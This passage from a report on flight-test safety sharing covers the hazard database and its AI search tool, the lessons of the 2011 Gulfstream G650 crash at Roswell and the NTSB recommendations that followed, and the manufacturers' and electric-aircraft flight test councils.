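Even so, the hazard tool's errors are mostly relevant records that it misses. Rogerson informally estimates that it finds 90 to 95 per cent of them, and he had seen it return an irrelevant record only once. At that rate, if 40 records bore on take-off tests, it would miss two to four. He didn't describe how the testers had counted the relevant records, and they would have had to count by hand to get a reliable figure. Users also can't see which records are missing. If the tool returned record 370 on the towed sensor but missed record 371, the answer would look complete and the crew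 might never inspect the cable.

The Flight Test Safety Committee's *Guidelines for Use* are more cautious than the talk. They warn that the tool's outputs are not validated, that it may invent information or sources, and that its answers may be incomplete or out of date. They strongly encourage having qualified experts review everything before anyone uses it in a test. The tool returns the original records, which removes much of the danger because users can read the source, but the model still writes the explanation of why a record matters.

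Rogerson put the fees for using the model at about $350 a month at the high end, with one of the more capable models. That comes to $4,200 a year, not counting storage and Bowers's pay as a contractor. The committee was still looking for ways to cover the costs.

The tool got its name through a contest, which the committee announced on its podcast, *On Condition*, before the workshop. After the workshop, Rogerson announced that SAFETY NET was available, with only the records from the old database. He asked for feedback and said the committee planned to add a way to submit new records, but gave no date.

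### Why did testers stop contributing?

The broken form is the simplest explanation for the lack of submissions in the database's last years. But submissions had slowed by 2014, and somebody would probably have repaired the form sooner if many testers had wanted to use it. Four other explanations are plausible: submitting took too much effort, lawyers objected, contributors got nothing in return, and no organisation was permanently responsible for funding the database.

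A useful comparison is NASA's Lessons Learned Information System, an online database where staff record lessons from their projects for colleagues elsewhere in the agency. Contributing didn't mean helping a competitor, and NASA funded the system and required its managers to draw on past lessons. If legal worries and funding were the whole problem, this database should have done well.

The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed NASA's programme and project managers for *Better Mechanisms Needed for Sharing Lessons Learned* (2002). It found that managers did not routinely identify, collect or share lessons, and that many were unfamiliar with lessons from other centres. Managers blamed a lack of time and a perception that NASA did not tolerate mistakes.

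Ten years later NASA's Inspector General, the agency's internal watchdog, found much the same in *Review of NASA's Lessons Learned Information System* (2012). Managers rarely consulted the system or added to it, and most centres had contributed very little for several years. Some managers found it outdated and hard to use, or thought it contained little that was relevant to their projects. NASA was spending about $750,000 a year on the system, and the Inspector General questioned whether that was a prudent investment.

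NASA appointed its first chief knowledge officer in 2012, making one person responsible for how the agency passes on what it learns. The database continued as one of several methods. The appointment shows that NASA took the problem seriously, but it doesn't show that more engineers began to use the database.

The audits suggest most clearly that money alone would not have saved the flight test database, since NASA's system had far more funding and still went largely unused. But funding does explain why the flight test site decayed. The FAA paid for it and NASA managed it, while the people who most wanted the database sat on a volunteer committee that controlled neither the budget nor the server.

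Legal review can't be the whole explanation either, since NASA's managers shared little even inside their own agency. But it is still an obstacle for companies, as the doubts among Oxford's colleagues show. A manufacturer's engineer has to overcome the lawyers' objections as well as everything that discouraged NASA's managers.

The remaining explanations are effort and reward, which fit both databases. Most of a hazard analysis already exists before anyone thinks of sharing it, but the tester still has to remove the company's details, get permission, fill in the form and wait weeks for reviewers. The tester gets nothing visible in return, whereas a workshop speaker gets questions, contacts and perhaps a prize. Removing names from a record eases lawyers' concerns, but it also takes away one of the main reasons to contribute, because the author can't get credit.

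Gaps in the database also tend to persist, because testers who find nothing about their kind of aircraft have little reason to come back and are unlikely to contribute what they learn. The database was probably most vulnerable to this when electric aircraft appeared, because the companies with the most new hazards to report found the least in it about their aircraft.

The committee's plan addresses some of these problems. Rogerson wants submission to take almost no effort and to include a built-in way to remove the contributor's identity. That would reduce the work of contributing and might reassure some lawyers, but it wouldn't give contributors any recognition. Judging from the early history, it might also help, at little expense, to have somebody telephone test departments and ask for their records, as the National Test Pilot School did before the database opened.

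## How did the lessons of the G650 crash reach other manufacturers?

The hazard database left out accidents, so testers who want to study them have to look in Dave Houle's archive, elsewhere on the Flight Test Safety Committee's website. The archive has almost nothing on the crash of a Gulfstream G650 business jet at Roswell, New Mexico, in April 2011. Yet that accident led federal investigators to ask the committee to act, and their reports and letters make it possible to date the spread of the lessons.

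### What Houle's files hold

The archive's eight volumes are scans of whatever Houle had kept. The Flight Test Safety Committee's *F.T. Accidents File 1 Index* covers all eight, despite its name. For each item it lists the volume and page, the aircraft, the date and, where Houle knew them, the manoeuvre, the cause and the numbers of people aboard, killed and injured. The archive has a short article on the 1935 crash of the B-17 prototype, followed by an accident report of about 60 pages. The index lists the cause of that crash as engaged gust locks, which hold a parked aircraft's control surfaces still. For many other aircraft Houle had only a clipping, and the index leaves the cause blank or lists it as "Unk".

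Houle's summaries are in an 80-page table, the Flight Test Safety Committee's *Flight Test Aircraft Accidents and Significant Incidents*. Two rows describe a wing dropping during a take-off test.

| | Embraer ERJ-135 | Gulfstream G650 |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Minimum unstick speed, the lowest speed at which the aircraft can leave the ground | Take-off performance with a simulated engine failure |
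| Event | Rolled left just after lift-off and dragged a wingtip; the crew continued the take-off and landed safely | Wing dropped as the nose came up; the wingtip touched the ground and the aircraft left the runway and burned |
| Cause | As the shortest of its family, it can raise its nose furthest before the tail touches; its wheels are further back, so the pilot needs more elevator; the nose rose almost to the stall | "TBD" (to be determined) |
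| Source | Investigators' summary and "personal knowledge" | *Aviation Week*, April 2011 |
| Aboard / killed | 3 / 0 | 4 / 4 |
| Date and place | 24 August 1999, Moses Lake, Washington | 3 April 2011, Roswell, New Mexico |

The date given for the G650 crash is a day late, and the cause has been left blank, although investigators published the cause in 2012. The index has no entry for the G650.

The Embraer row would have been useful to anyone planning the G650's take-off tests. It describes a similar event more than eleven years earlier, which the crew survived, and Houle supplied part of the explanation from personal knowledge. He also had the official report on a Bombardier Challenger 604 that apparently stalled on take-off at Wichita in 2000, killing three people. But the committee did not put his files online until 2020, and there is no evidence that Gulfstream's engineers had seen them.

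Another row shows how a lesson can fail to reach the next crew even within one company. Between November 1996 and January 1997, McDonnell Douglas had three accidents at Flagstaff, Arizona, while testing the heights and speeds from which its MD600N helicopter could land safely without engine power. Houle noted that the pilot and test engineer in the third accident had apparently not received information about an earlier one.

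When the Flight Test Safety Committee announced the archive in its newsletter, it asked readers to send similar material. Judging by the website, nobody has added to the collection. In March 2026, the committee's page for the archive, *Aviation Safety, Human Factors, and Aircraft Accident Investigation Related Web Sites*, still described eight files ending in 2011 and included a request for contributions.

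### What happened at Roswell

On 2 April 2011 a Gulfstream crew was testing G650 take-offs with one engine inoperative. As the aircraft left the ground, its right outer wing stalled and the wingtip struck the runway. The aircraft slid off the runway, hit a concrete structure and caught fire. The two pilots and two flight test engineers survived the impact but died from smoke and burns.

Federal investigators explained the accident in the NTSB's *Crash During Experimental Test Flight* (2012). A wing stalls at a lower angle to the airflow close to the ground than higher up. Gulfstream had estimated the difference at 1.6 degrees, but its analysis after the crash put it at about 3 degrees. It had therefore set the stall warning too high, so the pilots got no warning. Gulfstream had also miscalculated the take-off speeds, and the team kept trying to achieve speeds that were too low to reach. The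 same part of the wing had stalled on two earlier flights, and the company had not worked out why. According to AVweb's *NTSB Wants Changes After Gulfstream Crash*, the board's chairman, Deborah Hersman, said a lack of leadership was as much to blame as the loss of lift.

Gulfstream had seen similar rolls during its GIV and GV programmes, and had analysed them and controlled the risk. But the NTSB found that the hazard analyses for the G650's tests did not include a low-altitude stall or an uncommanded roll. The company had shrunk its flight test department between programmes, which a former director of flight test said made it "very difficult" to keep experience. It had also created a chief safety officer's post in 2000 and abolished it two years later because, according to a senior executive, there wasn't enough work. Neither competition nor legal review can explain why Gulfstream failed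 to pass the lesson on to its own G650 programme.

More sharing between companies would not necessarily have corrected the aerodynamic mistake either, because somebody first had to establish whether a wing could produce as much lift near the ground as in free air. Gulfstream's lead flight test engineer apparently assumed that it could. An engineer at another manufacturer had published much the same claim in a peer-reviewed paper in 2007, though other sources disagreed. After talking to other manufacturers and the FAA, the NTSB concluded that the industry as a whole might not recognise the danger.

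### What the investigators asked for

The NTSB adopted its report on 10 October 2012 with ten recommendations: five to the FAA, three to the committee and two to Gulfstream. It turned to the committee partly because the FAA had no formal oversight of a company's development tests, such as the one at Roswell, only of the certification tests that come later. The FAA could not have required Gulfstream to use an approved operations manual for the development tests, but the committee at least had a way to reach all the manufacturers.

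The NTSB's *Crash During Experimental Test Flight, Gulfstream Aerospace Corporation GVI (G650), N652GD*, a summary of the investigation, gives the wording of each recommendation. Of the five addressed to the committee and Gulfstream, four concern how the lessons should spread through the industry:

- A-12-59 asked the committee to work with the FAA on operating guidance that dealt with the failings at Gulfstream, and to encourage manufacturers to follow it.
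- A-12-60 asked the committee, again with the FAA, for guidelines on flight test safety programmes.
- A-12-61 asked the committee to encourage its members to warn airports and rescue crews about high-risk tests and coordinate with them.
- A-12-63 asked Gulfstream to tell other manufacturers and industry groups what it had learned from introducing a safety management system (SMS), meaning formal procedures for finding hazards, controlling risks and checking that the controls work.

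The NTSB issued recommendation A-12-61 because Gulfstream had not asked Roswell's fire service to stand by for the tests, although the service had offered to do so on request. The NTSB acknowledged that a faster response might not have saved the crew.

A-12-63 concerns how to run a safety programme, not the stall. To spread the aerodynamic lesson, the NTSB asked the FAA in A-12-54 to tell American and foreign manufacturers about the accident and advise them that a wing's maximum lift might be lower near the ground.

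### From the crash to the guidance

Moore's *NTSB issues flight test safety recommendations* reports that the NTSB distributed the recommendations on 23 October 2012 and asked for replies within 90 days. That gave the committee until 21 January 2013.

| Date | Step | Time since the crash |
|---|---|---|
| November 2011 | Gulfstream issues a revised flight test manual | 7 months |
| 10 October 2012 | NTSB adopts its report | 18 months |
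| 21 January 2013 | The 90 days run out | Nearly 22 months |
| 25 November 2014 | Committee sends its "initial response" | Nearly 3 years 8 months |
| February 2017 | Committee publishes operating guidance | 5 years 10 months |
| 5 October 2021 | FAA revises its risk management order | 10 years 6 months |

The Flight Test Safety Committee replied to the NTSB about 22 months late. This was probably its first reply, since the committee called it an "initial response" and has posted no earlier one. The NTSB had only requested an answer, and the committee, a volunteer body, faced no penalty for missing the date. Federal law does set a deadline for the FAA, which tells its staff, citing a 1974 statute, that its formal initial response must reach the NTSB within 90 days.

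In the letter, the committee marked all three recommendations "OPEN" and set new dates. It promised sample guides for airport rescue crews by March 2015, and SMS audit protocols and manufacturers' best practices by September 2015. The best practices would go into the shared hazard database, which was already receiving few new records.

The FAA refused to co-author the committee's letter asking manufacturers for those practices. This is surprising, because the NTSB had asked the FAA to collaborate and two FAA employees sat on the committee's board. The committee gave no reason, and said the FAA would still help collect and distribute the material. Manufacturers would have found a letter from their regulator harder to ignore, but some might have been less frank if they thought they were replying to the agency that certifies their aircraft.

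The Flight Test Safety Committee published its operating practices 17 months after its own September 2015 target. Its *Flight Test Operational Guidance* (2017) doesn't report how many manufacturers replied or attribute any practice to a particular company. By then the committee had also published a checklist for coordinating with airport rescue crews, which it announced in an undated notice, *New Recommended Practices Checklist*.

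The audit protocols, a set of questions for checking how well a company's SMS works, have taken longer to settle. The committee adapted them for flight testing from existing standards, including one for business aviation. It had posted a version by February 2017 but was still refining it, and it was still using the protocols in a group exercise at its 2024 workshop in Seattle. It isn't clear when the committee will consider them finished.

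Another recommendation, A-12-57, asked the FAA to include the committee's safety programme guidelines in the next revision of its flight test risk management order. The FAA issued the first revision after the 2017 guidance, *Aircraft Certification Service Flight Test Risk Management* (2021), almost nine years after the NTSB adopted its report. The FAA could put that order into effect much faster than the committee could spread its advice. Gant and Tower's *Release of Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) Order 4040.26C* directed the agency's flight test staff to use it immediately. However, the order binds only people taking part in certification testing. Gulfstream had voluntarily used an earlier version's risk assessment process for its development tests, but it did not need the FAA to approve the results before flying.

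The FAA has since begun another revision, and one of the topics is sharing safety reports, according to the Flight Test Safety Committee's workshop talk *Update on FAA Order 4040.26 Aircraft Cert Service Flight Test Risk Management*.

Only the NTSB can officially close a recommendation, so the committee's "OPEN" labels were its own assessment. The NTSB's *status definitions* distinguish, for example, between action that does what the board wanted and action that goes further. But the NTSB's summary of the accident lists the ten recommendations without their current status, so it doesn't show whether the board accepted the committee's work.

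### What manufacturers should do under the guidance

The nine-page guidance has eight sections, on subjects from the structure of the test organisation to training. Much of it corresponds closely to what the NTSB found at Gulfstream:

- Managers should put "control gates" into the test plan, where experts check that the team has analysed earlier results before it starts tests that depend on them. Gulfstream had gone on to its next take-off tests before analysing the minimum unstick speed data that it needed to set the speeds.
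- Teams should make full use of laboratories and simulators before flying. The NTSB thought Gulfstream's simulators would probably have been good enough to check the take-off speeds.
- Each team should decide who watches each critical measurement, which words stop a test and who may say them. Anyone who doubts the safety margin must call an abort. At Roswell, nobody in the trailer receiving the aircraft's data had the job of comparing its pitch angle with the agreed limit. When an engineer pointed out after two of the runs that the pitch had been high, the lead engineer and the pilot dismissed the remark.
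- Managers should answer for their staff's workload, track overtime and limit the length of the duty day. Gulfstream's lead engineer was planning the take-off tests, running them on board and developing a new take-off technique, while also preparing for tests with artificial ice on the wings.
- A critical event should bring the safety review board back together. Gulfstream's board did not meet again after either of the earlier rolls.
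- Companies should keep a current operating manual and train people to use it. Gulfstream's was out of date, and its pilots and engineers were unfamiliar with it.
- An independent safety officer should report to upper management and have the authority to stop testing. Gulfstream had no flight test safety officer at the time of the crash.

The committee also calls research into past lessons and similar hazard analyses a "non-negotiable" part of test planning. It recommends internal and external audits and a reporting system that does not focus on individual blame.

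Most of this advice is specific enough to change a test plan, but the guidance leaves each company to set the difficult numbers. For example, it recommends limits on the duty day without suggesting how many hours. It also doesn't mention the effect of the ground on a stalling wing, so a reader would need to read the NTSB's report or hear from the FAA to learn why the G650 stalled when it did.

The guidance is weakest on the SMS itself. The Flight Test Safety Committee describes organising existing safety practices into an SMS as "more an administrative exercise" than the creation of new processes. That may be true of some companies, but it was not true of Gulfstream. The company had a process for assessing risks before a test, which the FAA had accepted for certification tests, but it had no formal system for reporting operational safety events during test flights and no well-established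 way to check that its precautions still worked as the programme progressed. Those missing processes were the ones most likely to have exposed the problem with the wing.

Several of the recommended measures resemble changes that Gulfstream made after the accident. The company created the job of aviation safety officer, reporting to its president, and three safety manager jobs below it. Tom Huff, who joined Gulfstream as a safety manager in 2012, presumably took one of these jobs. By November 2014 he was also a director of the committee, and he later chaired it for more than two years, until Art Tomassetti succeeded him in 2020. The guidance doesn't list its writers, so how much Huff contributed is unknown, but he was on the committee's board and knew how Gulfstream was putting the lessons into practice.

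### What travelled quickly, and what needed an investigator

*Aviation Week* covered the crash the month it happened. Gulfstream quickly changed its own procedures. After an outside audit in the summer of 2011, it revised its manual in November and resumed the suspended take-off and landing performance tests in December. It briefed rival manufacturers in 2013, years before the committee's guidance appeared.

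The slow part was turning one company's accident into written advice for the others. The delay of five years and ten months was longer than the five years Gulfstream had to get the G650 certified under the rules in force when it applied. A competitor could have begun and finished a comparable programme in that time, but it would not have had to wait for the guidance, because the NTSB's full report was public from 2012. The delay is therefore better evidence of a volunteer committee's capacity than of when a diligent manufacturer could have learned the lessons.

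Without the NTSB, the public would have learned much less about the crash. Its investigators had the cockpit recording, internal emails and interviews with staff. They published one director's explanation that management avoided extending the schedule because people would then "take it a little bit easier". They also reported that the FAA had written to Gulfstream two days before the crash about its "overly aggressive schedule". Gulfstream accepted full responsibility for the accident but denied that schedule pressure had contributed. The NTSB concluded that it probably had. If other manufacturers had heard only Gulfstream's version, they might have learned about the stall but not why the team had kept flying.

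An NTSB report also carries less legal risk for a company than a frank account of its own, because US law bars the use of the board's reports as evidence in suits for damages. And the NTSB prompted the committee to write the guidance. The committee already published recommended practices on its website, so it might eventually have produced something similar, but it presented this document as its answer to A-12-59.

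The investigation began only after the fatal crash. The two earlier rolls were near misses, in which the wingtip did not touch the runway, but either could have revealed the mistake about the stall. Gulfstream's vice president in charge of the G650 programme had not heard about either roll before the crash, and the director of flight test had learned about the second only a few days beforehand.

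## What can a closed council of manufacturers do that an open workshop cannot?

In October 2013, Gulfstream privately explained the G650 accident to three other manufacturers at the first meeting of the Manufacturers Flight Test Council (MFTC) in Toulouse, where Airbus is based. The Flight Test Safety Committee was still preparing its reply to the NTSB at the time. Most of what outsiders can learn about the council comes from the committee's *MFTC*, a recording of a half-hour talk at the 2026 workshop in Fort Worth. The committee's programme for the event, *Flight Test Safety Workshop* (2026), lists the speakers as Terry Lutz, Keith Gittemeier and Dave Lewandowski. Lutz worked for Airbus when the council began, and Lewandowski is Bombardier's chief test pilot.

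### From a joint talk to eight manufacturers

In 2010, at a meeting in Anaheim, California, a Boeing colleague suggested to Lutz that their companies give a joint talk. A year later the heads of flight test at Airbus and Boeing, Fernando Alonso and Dennis O'Donoghue, came to Anaheim and agreed to form a group that would set competition aside, compare experiences and look for solutions to common problems. Old ties made this easier. Alonso had worked for the American manufacturer Douglas as a young engineer, and had attended the French test pilot school with Doug Benjamin, who later joined Boeing.

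Each company then let the other fly its new airliner. O'Donoghue and Benjamin flew the Airbus A380, and the following year Alonso, Lutz and a colleague flew the Boeing 787 in Seattle. Lutz dated the A380 visit to February 2011, but he also said it resulted from the 2011 Anaheim meeting, so it probably took place in 2012.

Alonso had a friend who ran testing at Embraer, and the founders invited him and Gulfstream to Toulouse. Dassault, Bombardier and Textron joined later, and the council invited ATR, which makes turboprop airliners, in 2021. Members now speak by telephone every week. The council is closed to the public and to most manufacturers, but its members meet four times a year with the American, European, Canadian and Brazilian regulators.

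The NTSB had published its full report a year before Gulfstream gave the briefing that Lutz called "the very first look" at the accident and what the company had learned. Gulfstream also spoke at an open workshop. An old programme from the Flight Test Safety Committee lists a talk by Paul Donovan and Jake Howard of Gulfstream, "A Tragic First". The workshop was in 2013 or later, because the same programme includes a talk on the first civil jet flight on pure biofuel, made in October 2012. It may have preceded the Toulouse meeting.

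The main difference was probably the chance to ask questions. The council tries to bring the visiting companies' representatives together with the host's test pilots and engineers, while workshop talks leave little time for questions. Nobody has published what Gulfstream said in Toulouse, so outsiders can't tell whether the company spoke more frankly there.

### Ice above 37,000 feet

Many jets keep ice off their wings with hot air from the engines. This uses extra fuel, so some newer designs reduce or stop the flow at high altitude. The standard icing conditions in the certification rules reach only 22,000 feet for long stretches of cloud and 30,000 feet for short, more intense ones. Regulators therefore wanted proof that these aircraft would be safe in ice higher up. In Europe, EASA's *Aeroplane Ice Protection System operation above the maximum altitudes of CS-25 Appendix* (2019) required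 manufacturers to show that an aircraft could fly safely in ice up to its ceiling, or to forbid pilots to fly in icing conditions above the altitude for which they had shown this.

Gittemeier said the council's biggest question was how to show this safely. The critical condition is at the aircraft's ceiling, so a crew would have to climb there with artificial ice shapes on the airframe. If a shape came off and went into an engine, the crew could lose that engine and possibly cabin pressure. Even if it missed the engine, the aircraft would have ice shapes on only one side, at high speed in thin air.

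The council worked on the problem for several years with the Aerospace Industries Association, a US trade body, and a working group on engine icing. Several members pooled flight data and found no icing above 37,000 feet. They also used the data to set limits on how much liquid water an aircraft would meet and for how long. According to Gittemeier, EASA then revised its requirement to include the new limits. The limits are also in F3120, the *Standard Specification for Ice Protection for General Aviation Aircraft*, which includes an instruction for applicants to ask their own authority how they may use it. A business jet that can climb to 51,000 feet should therefore no longer need ice tests for the top 14,000 feet of its altitude range.

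The physics supports the finding. Ice builds up on a wing from liquid droplets, and EASA assumed that none exist below −40 °C. In the standard atmosphere, the air at 37,000 feet is about −56 °C, so it would have to be about 16 degrees warmer than standard for droplets to exist there.

But the same EASA document cites two icing encounters that a Boeing engineer reported in 1963, a "severe" one at 37,000 feet and another at 39,000, which is above the council's limit. The second may have been a mistake or a very rare event, but the council has not published its data, so nobody outside can check how many flights it covers. The number matters because even if crews had flown through 300 clouds above 37,000 feet and found no ice, the true rate could still be as high as one cloud in a hundred. The location of the flights matters too, because EASA had no data on icing over warm tropical oceans. AIN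 (2026) reported that in August 2026 EASA was still calling for more research on icing at higher altitudes and pointing to important gaps in the data.

### The sudden engine cut

The FAA's *Flight Test Guide* explains that when one engine stops, the thrust of the other turns the aircraft's nose to one side, and the pilot needs the rudder to hold it straight. The rudder loses force as the aircraft slows. Below the minimum control speed, it can no longer hold the nose straight, so manufacturers have to measure and publish that speed.

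Crews measure minimum control speed in two ways. In the static test, one engine is already off or idling while the other gives full thrust, and the pilot slows down gradually until the aircraft can no longer fly straight. In the dynamic test, the crew cuts an engine suddenly and the pilot has to regain control. The published speed has to satisfy both tests.

The dynamic test is more dangerous. The crew flies slowly with the nose high, and stays low because engines give the most thrust there. A pilot who presses the wrong rudder pedal makes the turn worse. Gittemeier added that today's large engines don't respond well to repeated sudden cuts.

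Members compared more than 40 years of their results and found no case in which the dynamic test gave the higher speed. The council has drafted a proposal to replace the sudden cut with simulation and analysis of other single-engine tests. No rule has changed yet. The FAA wants one or two companies to present the method before it writes its own paper, and Gittemeier described talks with the other authorities as equally promising.

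Darren McDonald of Boeing is a likely contributor to this work. The Flight Test Safety Committee says he has been one of the council's main facilitators since 2014, and its *Darren McDonald Award Citation* describes him as a recognised expert in minimum control speed testing who works with specialists at other major manufacturers.

The safety argument for dropping the test is strong if the data are complete. Every new programme exposes a crew to an engine cut at low height and low speed, and in four decades the test results have never changed a published speed. The rules also provide a margin by requiring the speed at which a pilot raises the nose on take-off to be at least 5 per cent above the minimum control speed.

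Even so, somebody independent should examine the data first, for reasons that have nothing to do with the council's honesty:

- The speakers didn't say how many aircraft types they had compared. If there were 60, a record without exceptions would still be compatible with an exception in one new type out of 20.
- They didn't say how close the two speeds were. If the dynamic figure was usually 10 knots lower, an exception is unlikely. If it was often within a knot, a slightly different aircraft could reverse the order.
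- The next aircraft may not resemble the old ones. It may have larger engines, which turn the nose harder when they stop, or new flight control software.
- A simulation inherits its designers' assumptions. Gulfstream's analysis of the G650's stall near the ground looked sound to the company until the crash.

Every company that supplied data would also save money if the FAA dropped the test. The FAA could reduce these doubts by asking for the complete results and by still requiring the sudden cut for designs that differ greatly from those in the data.

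Manufacturers can also propose changes to test rules through the FAA's Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee (ARAC), which leaves a public record. ARAC's *Controllability During Low Speed OEI RTO* (2018) concerns a related problem, how to keep an aircraft straight when an engine fails early in the take-off run and the pilot brakes to a stop. A Boeing engineer co-chaired the working group, so the industry has influence there too. A letter on the FAA's website discusses an FAA dissent recorded in one of the group's reports.

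### A common language for test crews

During many tests, engineers on the ground watch the aircraft's data by radio link and talk to the crew. Each company has its own phrases, which is awkward for new staff from elsewhere and for regulators' pilots, who fly with many manufacturers. The existing lists were either very military or covered only the exchanges between two pilots. The council therefore wrote its own. Some of the calls in MFTC's *Standard Calls for Flight Test Crews* are:

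| Call | From | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| "Hold" | Ground or crew | Not ready; the crew keeps the present configuration and speed |
| "3, 2, (silence), Mark" | Ground or crew | The test input begins on "Mark" |
| "Stop test" | Ground | Not an emergency; the crew pauses but may stay at the test speed |
| "Abort", three times | Ground | Emergency; the crew recovers at once and discusses it later |
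| "Push", three times | Ground | Push the nose down and accelerate, mostly in stall tests |

The person counting down stays silent in place of "one" and releases the microphone button so that somebody else can still call an abort, since two people can't transmit at once on the same frequency. The council chose "abort" over "knock it off" because it has fewer syllables and is quicker to say three times. The council also prefers "standby" to saying nothing, since a crew that hears nothing can't tell whether the engineers are thinking or the radio link has failed.

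Any company can use the list immediately, and it is the only one of the council's main results that an outsider can read in full. It is not binding and has not changed any regulation. An open workshop could probably have produced it too, since nobody had to reveal a secret.

### Stall training for airline pilots

The council has had the least success with stall training. According to Gittemeier, US rules from 2010 require airlines to train pilots to recognise, avoid and recover from a stall, which they define as an actual loss of lift. Pilots therefore have to enter a full stall in a simulator.

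The council objects that not every simulator models a full stall accurately. Simulators must also roll the aircraft randomly at the stall, even if the real aircraft has protections that prevent this. And trainees have to fly past all the warnings they should obey while concentrating on slowing by exactly one knot per second, something airline pilots never normally do. The council would prefer to have the simulator fly the approach to the stall, so that trainee and instructor can pay attention to the warnings and the feel of the aircraft.

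The council has written to the FAA's simulator programme, spoken to the international pilots' federation and commented on the FAA's draft guidance. It was still waiting for an answer in May 2026. Gittemeier cited no pooled data in this case. The members know how their aircraft stall, but they would need evidence from airline training, which manufacturers don't run, to show that pilots learn less from the present exercise. Pilots may also gain something from flying a full stall by hand that they would miss if the simulator flew it.

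### What the members gain

The council's founders were executives who could let a rival fly a new airliner, and their companies later contributed decades of test results. An engineer at a workshop usually can't authorize either. The council can also speak for the whole group. After a Sukhoi Superjet crashed during a test at Keflavik in Iceland, the airport operator stopped all flight testing there. Manufacturers valued the airport for its strong, steady winds and two perpendicular runways, which let a crew test in a crosswind and then land normally into the wind.

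Lutz said the council had to go through diplomats in Paris, Washington and Iceland to get a meeting with the operator. Bjarni Tryggvason, a Canadian astronaut born in Iceland, finally arranged the meeting. Manufacturers may now test crosswind landings there again under strict conditions. The FAA checks each test plan for safety first, and automatic landing tests are still not allowed.

Lewandowski's story about flight permits is the best evidence that closed meetings encourage candour. As a new test pilot, he read the conditions on the FAA's experimental permits and then ignored them, as everyone else seemed to. Some thirty years later, as a chief test pilot who would have to answer for any problem, he raised the issue in the council's meetings with regulators. Transport Canada corrected his permits straight away, the FAA told the officials who write permits to consult an operations inspector,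 and his local FAA office waived almost all of the troublesome wording. He described this to an open audience only after he had the waiver. But the FAA, which could have penalised him, took part in the closed discussions, so he may have needed the other manufacturers' support more than secrecy.

### Who stays outside

Small firms can't easily get these benefits. Cirrus has a director on the open committee, but the speakers did not name it among the council's members. They did not name Sukhoi either, although its accident closed Keflavik to everyone.

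Individuals can still carry information out of the group. McDonald is also a director of the open committee, and one of the Gulfstream testers who gave the prize-winning talk on single-engine approaches represents the company on the council, according to the Flight Test Safety Committee's *AFCS Single Engine Approach Test Safety Improvement*. At the FAA's suggestion, the council also brought helicopter makers to its 2024 meeting, and those makers founded their own council later that year. But a start-up depends on a member choosing to share information with it.

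Large rivals can cooperate more openly than this. In 2011 the Flight Safety Foundation, an independent safety body, led a team from Airbus, Boeing, Bombardier and Embraer, according to its *Functional Check Flights* page. The team organised a symposium on the flights that check whether an aircraft's systems work properly, and anyone can download the foundation's compendium on the subject.

### What competition law allows

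Competition law applies to any meeting of rivals, though the three speakers did not mention it. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, but exchanging information is not automatically illegal. In *United States v. United States Gypsum Co.* (1978), the Supreme Court said the most important factors in judging an exchange are the structure of the industry and the nature of the information. The industry's structure counts against aircraft makers, since so few companies build large jets. But the nature of the information is in their favour as long as they discuss hazards and old test results, and not prices, delivery dates or the performance of unannounced aircraft.

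Technical meetings between competitors can lead to violations of competition law. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had used such meetings to avoid competing on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the cartel. The Commission did not object to other parts of the cooperation, such as a standard filler neck for the cleaning fluid. By that reasoning, a shared list of radio calls should be safe, but a private agreement to do no more testing than the law requires could be illegal.

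US law generally lets competitors petition the government together, even for a change that would save them all money, so it probably would not stop the council from asking the FAA to drop an expensive test. Only the FAA could stop the change if the replacement turned out to be less safe.

### The open council for electric aircraft

Testers of electric aircraft formed a council instead. Al Lawless, an engineer at Aurora Flight Sciences, founded the E-VTOL Flight Test Council in the summer of 2020 to cover all electric aircraft and new designs that take off vertically. He told Alcock (2020) that many of the companies pioneering these aircraft were start-ups with few connections in the industry. By November 2020 the council had 160 members, including manufacturers, suppliers, the FAA and EASA. A year later it had 230, according to *The E-VTOL Flight Test Council's Pioneering Year* (Lawless,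 2021).

Anyone can join the council without paying a fee or belonging to a society. Its charter, on the Vertical Flight Society's *E-VTOL Flight Test Council* page, limits members to non-proprietary information and commits the council to share all its discussions, papers and recordings. The council probably heard Taylor Oxford's appeal for hazard records.

The council is still active. *The E-VTOL Flight Test Council* (Lawless, 2025) reports that it met every two weeks for a hundred meetings, then switched to monthly meetings in 2025 because regulators had become clearer about their plans and the industry had begun to consolidate. Two of its four committees closed after finishing their reports. One of these had originally aimed to design a certification process for new cockpits and ground-control stations, but gave that up and delivered summaries of existing guidance instead.

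The open workshop's members have published papers on what testers should know about batteries, electric engines and hydrogen, and have commented formally on the FAA's proposed rules. Lawless, who founded the workshop, believes its meetings also had informal influence, because in 2020 the authorities had only rough ideas about certifying these aircraft and could hear testers' concerns early. The products he lists include no pooled flight data like the closed council's. The ban on proprietary information is probably one reason, but the industry was also too new to have 40 years of results to pool.

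The two councils seem to have little contact. When Lewandowski recommended the idea to other groups at Fort Worth, he said he didn't have much information about the electric aircraft testers but assumed they would have the same success.

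## Has the sharing made flight testing safer?

The workshops, the database and the councils exist to prevent accidents, but nobody has shown with numbers that they do. There seems to be no published accident rate for professional flight testing, before or after the Flight Test Safety Committee's founding in 1994, because no organisation adds up the hours that test crews fly. The remaining evidence is incomplete accident counts, research on other industries, and individual cases, some of which suggest that sharing helps and others that it doesn't.

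### Counts without a rate

The first issue of the Flight Test Safety Committee's newsletter, in January 2019, carried the headline "24 Dead in 15 Accidents since 2011". Tom Huff, then the chairman, had presented the count. According to the article, the numbers varied with who reported them and what they classed as flight test. The team testing the Airlander, a British hybrid of airship and aeroplane, then asked the committee to add the team's own mishap. In the next issue, the committee acknowledged that it still had to discuss which events belonged on the list. In March 2025 it ran the headline again as "X Dead in Y Accidents since 2011?"

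The number of deaths depends heavily on which flights are counted. In April 2025 a Twin Otter on a local test flight crashed off Hua Hin in Thailand, killing all six people aboard, according to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives' *Crash of a Hawker 800XP near Bath*, a page that also covers other crashes. The aircraft was about eight years old, so a count of tests of new designs would probably leave it out. Counting every test flight would add six deaths, equal to a quarter of Huff's total.

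Dave Houle's accident table covers a longer period. The Flight Test Safety Committee's copy has 51 entries for 1995 to 2011: 37 in the first eight years, 11 in the next eight, and three in the early months of 2011. The 70 per cent drop between the two eight-year periods, while the workshops were running, probably reflects how Houle collected his material rather than a fall in accidents. The table has 12 entries for 1996 and none for 2007 or 2008. It includes a homebuilt aircraft that lost its propeller and landed safely, but omits four events from 1995 and January 1996 that appear in the committee's index to his files.

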